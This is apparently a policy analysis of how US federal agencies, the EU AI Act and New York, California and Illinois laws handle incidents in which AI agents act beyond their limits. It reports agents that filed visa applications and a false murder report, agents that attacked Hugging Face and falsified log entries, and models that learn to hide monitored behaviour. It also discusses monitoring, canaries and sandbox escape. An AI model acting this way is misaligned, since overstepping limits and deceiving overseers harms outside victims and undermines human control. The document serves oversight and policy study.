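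The task force gave its response to Axios on Friday 9 October. Besides prompt reports and repairs, it demanded that companies cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. It told Anthropic to be open with the public and everyone affected, and to make amends to those it had harmed. The task force's leaders wrote that delay "will not be tolerated". Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement applied to every AI company but did not explain how the government would enforce it.

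Anthropic had already reported the visa applications before the task force made its demand. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the demand led to any reporting or repairs.

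The demand also left "immediately" undefined. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the nine-day delay. To shorten the 72-day delay, an authority would have to make developers search their test records promptly. The statement, as reported, did not include that requirement.

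### Looking for a legal basis

The June export letter had at least cited a law and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", The Straits Times reported. The government would need a different legal authority for the October demand.

The accord is the weakest candidate because it is not legally binding and only six companies signed it. It might still help the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September, the FTC could pursue a company that hides known security weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. A developer that publicly promises to report incidents and then conceals one would be easier to pursue than one that promised nothing. Without a misleading statement, the FTC would normally have to show substantial harm to consumers, which the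 20 unprocessed visa forms seem unlikely to have caused.

The FTC was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an agency official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. In an investigation, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. This power is closer to a duty to report than anything in the task force's statement, but companies only have to provide what the FTC requests.

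Securities law requires a publicly traded company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded in October, and few investors would have considered the visa forms material. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, but the model had exposed no such data. A few states also set reporting deadlines for AI developers.

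The Justice Department could prosecute a company that knowingly or recklessly let its agents commit a crime. Executive Order 14409 prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But those laws punish the break-in, not the failure to report it, so the prospect of prosecution gives a company a reason not to report it.

CNA's explainer concludes that a developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour causes a harm that existing laws cover. The best existing tool may be the information clause of the Defense Production Act, despite its small fines. As far as is publicly known, the task force did not invoke it.

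Procurement gives the government more practical influence. An agency can write reporting duties into its contracts with developers, although this takes time and covers only its suppliers. The government can also threaten to end its business with a company. Two weeks before the task force's statement, a court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic could not dismiss such a threat. In filings for its planned stock market listing, the company warned investors that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that such filings list possible risks and do not prove that the government plans anything. Such pressure works best on companies that depend on the government or are already in dispute with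 it, and would do little to make a developer with no federal business report an incident.

### The task force's first weeks

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael took on the job of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

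Two days later Clayton said that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that his task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. If so, no court could yet enforce the duty the task force had announced on 9 October.

CISA, which already receives incident reports from pipeline operators, has no seat on the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who think the group could therefore struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

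### The key practices of 16 October

The day after the charter, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently the new name of CAISI, which had tested Fable's safeguards. The document is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

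It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company notices. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A "near-miss" is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

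Under this definition, the visa applications look like a control incident. The definition excludes actions that result mainly from an attacker's instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page that the agent reads, so it leaves out most jailbreaks, which Michael's reporting system is supposed to cover. A developer may need to classify an incident before it knows what caused it.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the ten practices, which the document groups into five stages.

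| Stage | What the document recommends |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access their task needs, through a monitored network gateway; watch for attempts to copy model weights; build ways to stop agents quickly; hold drills |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do; monitor the model, its software, the machine and the network; plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal an agent that has strayed; attack the monitors to test them |
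| Respond | Stop affected runs automatically and pause similar agents; preserve weights and tamper-resistant logs; cancel any passwords or keys the agents obtained |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies; check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work; replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | Tell those whose systems the agents compromised; meet legal duties; share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily; inform the public where appropriate |

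Several recommendations address problems from the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood had relied on a model that took part in the attack, so one recommendation is for investigators to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check them with models from a different family. Another is for developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security.

Another recommendation, "training-safe recovery", concerns incidents that happen during a model's training. If a developer carelessly penalises the behaviour that its monitors caught, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The repair should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

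A regulator could turn much of this list into an order, because inspectors could check whether a developer had kept its logs, tested its shutdown mechanism and replayed the incident before restarting. But they would need deadlines, and the only timing mentioned in summaries of the document is a recommendation to inform the public "as early as feasible" (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The document recommends outside auditors but leaves the decision to restart with the company's senior leaders, as OpenAI did in August.

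A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document was written for developers and neglected their victims. He counted about 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The document does ask developers to notify victims and share timelines and transcripts with them. But notification can be slow, so a victim may have to find the intrusion alone. By his account, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model. His company would gain from stronger demand for monitoring, but the delays support his point.

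The practices could still gain some legal force. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, which could matter in lawsuits, contracts and insurance. A developer that ignored them might lose a negligence case, but probably years after the incident, and only if someone was harmed and sued.

### Who would get relief from liability

On 4 November Michael promised to publish, "in the next week or two", all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he argued that Congress might pass a law that killed the industry if there was no framework the public could trust. Such a list would show developers which parts of the October demand, if any, they could be penalised for ignoring. Reuters' account of the task force's next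 meeting, eight days later, does not mention the list.

At that meeting, on 12 November, the task force discussed incentives for disclosure, but Bloomberg and Reuters disagreed about whom it wanted to protect. Citing an unnamed official, Bloomberg reported that the task force advised agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News carried that account in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Reuters' account, which CNA carried in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, said the protection was for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that disclosed weaknesses or attacks.

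Reuters is probably closer. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes the task force's concern for "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". This describes companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. An AI company could be one of them, as Hugging Face was in July. But a developer whose own agents carried out an attack would not fit the description, so it would get no new protection and would still face the 9 October warning.

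The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives companies legal protection when they monitor their networks for threats and share what they find with each other and the government. But Congress had extended it only briefly in September, and it was due to lapse in early December. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, warns that without the Act, companies' lawyers could stop them from sharing threat information.

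Michael told the meeting that he was making progress with developers on standards for reporting incidents. But according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the administration had not announced any mandatory requirement by mid-November. NIST was planning more voluntary guidance and a study of what AI incident reports should contain (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

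### Penalties for silence and protection for reports

A threat of punishment works only if a company expects the government to find out about an incident it hides. Companies do run some risk of discovery, since independent researchers found several of the agent incidents before the developers disclosed them. But near-misses usually leave no trace outside the company, so the government will seldom learn about one unless the company chooses to report it.

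A company that volunteers the information takes a legal risk. As Hoefer explains, a candid report may reveal what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The task force increased this risk because one of the officials asking for reports also runs the agency investigating the companies. With no stated penalty for silence, a developer's lawyers would be weighing the vague political risk of withholding a report against the fairly specific legal risk of submitting one.

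To encourage prompt reporting, American aviation usually spares pilots a penalty for breaking a rule by mistake if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement for AI near-misses would do the public little harm, because no victim would lose a legal claim.

Legal protection for developers is harder to justify when an incident causes harm. If a developer could escape liability by reporting that its agents had broken into a hospital, the hospital might have to pay for the damage. A law could instead penalise developers that miss the reporting deadline and stop regulators from using a timely report as evidence against the developer that filed it, while leaving victims free to sue.

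The task force cannot create that arrangement by advising agencies. An agency can decline to bring its own cases for a year, but that decision doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Unless the agency also promises never to use the reports, it could rely on them once the year ends.

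## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the kind of legal basis the White House task force lacked in October 2026. The Commission can demand information from AI developers, test their models, require them to reduce risks, and take a model off the European market. It has been able to enforce these powers with fines since 2 August 2026. By the end of November it had sent developers two rounds of questions but, as far as is publicly known, had not ordered any of them to change their security.

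### The cybersecurity duty

This part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting order.

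Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. Developers must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act does not define "adequate", so the duty can require more as the threat increases. Defences that are adequate against criminals may become inadequate within months if a foreign intelligence service starts targeting the developer. However, the developer can dispute when the threat changed and what it should have done in response.

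PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. This delay does not apply to the newest frontier models.

### The security chapter of the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Code's safety and security chapter requires each signatory to write and follow a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks.

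For security, a signatory first sets a "security goal", which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. A draft from March 2025 required at least RAND's SL3, but the final Code specifies no level and lets each company decide whether to expect an attack by a state. If a government warned a developer that a foreign service planned to steal its weights, the developer could hardly leave that service out of its goal.

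The Code lists measures for reaching the goal. Signatories must keep a register of the devices that hold unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and restrict who can access them. They must also check the backgrounds of people with access, run models in sandboxes so that a model cannot copy its own weights out, and have outsiders review their security. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, as US nuclear plants could under their orders. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

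Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate. The Code's examples include a model with materially new capabilities, a safeguard that has become much less effective, and a serious incident or near miss involving the company's own model or a similar one. The Hugging Face attack should therefore have prompted OpenAI's competitors to consider a reassessment too. But the Code sets no fixed deadline for completing one. The AI Office receives the new framework within five business days after the company confirms it, which may be long after the threat changed.

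The deadlines for reporting incidents are more precise and depend on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

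The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but it may not have been legally required to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the attack caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably none of the other harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance, like the Code, also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

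### Developers that have not signed

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, states that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

A developer that has not signed the Code of Practice still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the developer compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that developers that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how these developers work.

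The Code's exact deadlines do not bind a developer that has not signed it, so the Commission would have to argue in each case what "without undue delay" means. Signing can also reduce a developer's fine, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

### From an alert to a recall

The formal steps can begin with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the members and must set out the relevant facts and reasons. The Commission can use its powers after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not have to. It can also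 act without an alert.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the Board. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and allows access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The evaluators could therefore examine some of a developer's security. But these articles give them no express power to enter and search the developer's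 offices, a power the European Commission has over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

Article 93 contains the measures, and its wording creates a problem for security. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces it, the Commission can request:

- Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representatives in the EU.
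- Measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk.
- Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The cybersecurity duty is in Article 55, which the first item does not mention, so the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model before requesting better protection of its weights. The list sets no such condition for withdrawing the model, which makes the harsher measure, as written, easier to request than the milder one. A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why nothing milder would work.

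The Commission can avoid some of this difficulty by negotiating. If a developer offers commitments during a "structured dialogue" to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The US government obtained Anthropic's promises over Fable in June through a similar exchange, but with much less legal structure.

Article 94 gives developers the protections in a 2019 regulation on product safety enforcement. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it imposes a measure. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

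A developer that ignores a "request" under Article 93 risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, or refusing access to a model. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

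### The questions of August and November 2026

The Commission sent its first information requests under Article 91 in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, so they must have gone out by then. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, most of which were apparently about copyright and training data.

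A smaller group of leading developers had to answer questions about security. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). The Commission withheld the recipients' names until October, when Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026)).

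The Commission's questions covered the physical, human and AI-related threats to a model, tests by outside experts, and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

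The deadlines are not public, but all the companies had answered by 9 November, about eleven weeks after the requests. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists them: how many incidents there had been, which ones had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

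ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. The Code's reporting deadlines, like the White House demand, do not speed up the discovery of incidents.

In November Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possible next step, although some news reports described the requests as an investigation. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, and no formal alert has become public. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market.

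### Models that escape during testing

The Commission's authority over the summer's incidents is uncertain because the models were still in testing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, think this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

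The Commission disagrees. One of its officials said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing itself, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

This reading makes sense as policy, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. It fits the text less well, because the exemption depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, not on where the model's effects occur. The Commission's case is probably strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol and weakest for the research model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

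The timing of the exemption is also a problem for an interim requirement. If the Commission gains authority only after a model has escaped and caused harm, it cannot order a better sandbox beforehand. Signatories have promised to secure their models throughout development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act.

### Interim measures before an investigation ends

The Commission claims a power to impose interim measures. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, lets it order them even before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission must first find that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and that, on a first look at the evidence (prima facie), the developer has infringed the Act.

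The regulation gives only one example of such an order, preventing a model's release, so others seem possible, such as restricting access to the weights. But the power does not help if a model has become more dangerous and its developer has broken no rule, so the Commission would have to argue that safeguards that were adequate before the change are no longer adequate.

Article 70 of the DSA gives the Commission a similar power over the largest online platforms and search engines, but with important differences.

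| | AI Act implementing regulation, Article 5(3) | DSA, Article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before proceedings open | In the context of proceedings that may lead to a finding of non-compliance |
| What must be at risk | Health, safety or another public interest the Act protects | Serious damage to users of the service |
| Evidence of infringement | Prima facie | Prima facie |
| Duration | No limit stated | A specified period, renewable if necessary |
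| Fine for disobeying | Not expressly provided | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The most important difference is that Parliament and the member states wrote the DSA's power to order interim measures into the law itself, while the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not mention such measures. Article 101 only required the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that might end in a fine. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may add detail to a law in this way but may not supplement or amend it. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not given it.

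The Commission could rely on *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The court reasoned that the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. It required the measures to be temporary and limited to what the situation needed.

A short ban on releasing a model would probably survive a legal challenge, because Article 93 already allows the Commission to restrict a model. An order to rebuild a sandbox or limit copies of the weights would be easier to challenge, because Article 93 makes such measures depend on an evaluation. The Commission could reduce the risk by setting an expiry date and citing Article 93 as well, which would also make it easier to fine a developer that refused.

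### How quickly the Commission could act

The Commission has not yet used these interim measures, so any estimate of how quickly they would work has to come from other areas of EU law. In April 2024, the Commission was concerned that TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, might be addictive. On 17 April, it gave TikTok 24 hours to provide a risk assessment. On 22 April, it opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act and threatened to suspend the rewards, giving TikTok two days to reply. TikTok voluntarily withdrew the rewards on 24 April, a week after the first demand.

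The TikTok case was a favourable one, because the Commission could point to a missing document and TikTok could switch off one feature without disrupting the rest of its service. In a 2019 competition case against the chipmaker Broadcom, the Commission took almost four months to move from formal objections to an interim order.

The table gives rough estimates for an AI model, counted from when the panel takes up the problem. The ordinary route ends with a request for measures under Article 93.

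| Step | Interim measure | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Panel agrees an alert | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Developer answers questions | 1 to 3 days | 3 to 11 weeks |
| AI Office evaluates the model | Omitted | 4 to 12 weeks |
| Developer replies to the proposed measure | 2 days to 2 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Commission drafts and adopts the decision | 2 to 5 days | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Total | About 1 to 4 weeks | About 3 to 7 months |

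Two weeks is a reasonable guess for the least time the Commission would need to adopt an interim measure, because its lawyers would expect a legal challenge to the first one and would want a solid record. The US Transportation Security Administration took about three weeks to issue its directive after the Colonial Pipeline attack, though that directive covered about a hundred companies.

Getting access to the model could take longer than estimated. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. Article 92 obliges the developer to give access, but doing so without an export licence might be a crime in the United States.

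The AI Office is also small, with around 125 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher total and indicates that fewer than a third worked on AI safety. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments, which should make evaluations faster once they are ready.

### Proportionality and trade secrets

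EU law requires a measure to be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary. Withdrawing a model from the European market would be a questionable response to poor protection of its weights, because European customers would lose the model while a thief could still copy the weights from a server in the United States. A threat to withdraw the model might persuade the developer to improve its security, but the Commission could more easily defend an order that addressed the weakness directly, such as one to remove unnecessary copies of the weights.

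Developers would also prefer more say over the rules. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, can keep up with fast-changing risks. Such practices could help the Commission decide what counts as adequate protection, but they would be less useful in an emergency where every company had made the same mistake.

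The implementing regulation protects trade secrets in fairly detailed terms. If the Commission issues preliminary findings, the developer receives the documents mentioned in them, with other companies' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full versions but cannot share them, even with the developer that hired them. A company that does not identify its own secrets by the Commission's deadline may lose protection for them.

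The stronger objection is that an evaluation could weaken the developer's security. The Commission can request as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights, and can require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Switching off logging stops the developer from learning which tests the Commission is running and preparing the model for them, but it also means the developer might not notice if a spy took over an evaluator's account. Evaluators must follow security protocols, but the regulation sets no minimum level of protection against hackers working for a state.

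The Commission could reduce this danger by testing models on the developer's own machines, so that no copy of the weights leaves them. Someone independent of both the Commission and the developer could keep the logs sealed and open them only if there were signs of a break-in.

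## US state laws: reporting deadlines and independent audits

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large frontier AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. New York can add some requirements by emergency rule, and Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. However, none of the laws clearly lets an official order a developer to tighten its security when a threat changes.

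### Three similar laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's text with language close to California's. The maximum penalties had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut them by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

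Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. The Illinois reporting deadlines and penalties in the table come from Carahsoft, a government technology supplier.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
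|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer learns of it |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
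| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties. Even $3 million is far below the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover.

New York will also have a register of large developers. From January 2027, a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and three contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The register would help in an emergency because officials would know whom to call. The Act does not let the office refuse a developer for poor security, so the register is not a licensing system.

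The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

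### Stolen weights that nobody has to report

In California and New York, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to tell either state. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have to report the theft within five days.

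The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It required developers to report any theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. The amendment replaced that definition with California's. Illinois probably uses California's definition too, since its law follows the same template.

Developers must report some incidents even if no one is injured. One example is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified some log entries, so a regulator could argue that the attack qualified. OpenAI could reply that the false entries found were small experiments that did not raise the risk of catastrophe.

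### Enforcing a developer's own plan

Each large developer must publish what the laws call a frontier AI framework. Among other things, it must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably means not made public, so the phrase would include the weights of a model that customers use over the internet. The clause does not mention research know-how or undisclosed software vulnerabilities that a model has found.

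In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee describes the Illinois law as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. This duty probably also applies through the framework.

California and New York do not set a minimum level of security. A developer whose framework plans only for ordinary criminals complies if it follows that framework. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate", but no official has to approve the result. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

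A framework must also explain what would cause the developer to update it, and this requirement could make the laws more useful in an emergency. Suppose a developer wrote that it would delete spare copies of its weights within a week of a credible warning about government-backed hackers. If it then ignored such a warning, the Attorney General could sue. But the developer chooses the wording, and a vaguer promise carries less legal risk.

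California's officials can do little beyond this. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the law expressly lets it make rules only to recognise equivalent federal reporting requirements. The Attorney General can ask a court for penalties. Either could warn a developer about a new threat, but could not use SB 53 to order it to disconnect a server.

### New York's emergency rules

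DIGIT has more power because it can make rules "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act. The Act also lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad and notes that the Department of Financial Services has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

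New York agencies must normally allow at least 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule. An agency can skip the comment period if it finds that it must adopt the rule immediately to protect public health, safety or general welfare, and that following the normal procedure would be against the public interest. An emergency rule lasts at most 90 days, and the agency can readopt it for up to 60 days at a time, according to the state statute reproduced in Justia's *Rule Making Procedure* (2022). The agency must publish the rule's expiry date, the facts behind the emergency and how long it expects the need to last.

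These limits suit an interim requirement. The emergency notice can also serve as the proposal for a permanent rule, so a 60-day comment period can end before the emergency rule's first 90 days run out. TSA took more than three years after its first pipeline directive to propose a permanent rule. However, the statute sets no limit on the number of readoptions, so New York could also renew an emergency rule for years.

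The emergency procedure lets DIGIT make rules faster but doesn't widen its powers. DIGIT could probably require every large developer to report within a week how many people can copy its unreleased weights, or whether its framework covers a newly discovered kind of attack. TSA's first directive similarly required contacts, reports and an assessment of gaps.

A rule ordering developers to delete copies of their weights would be easier to challenge, because the Act leaves the choice of safeguards to developers and the additional requirements it mentions all concern information. According to Spangler, Hochul has said that the state could require an AI "kill switch". That would probably need a new law for the same reason.

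### The Illinois audit

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, the auditor checks the developer against its own safety framework. Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended.

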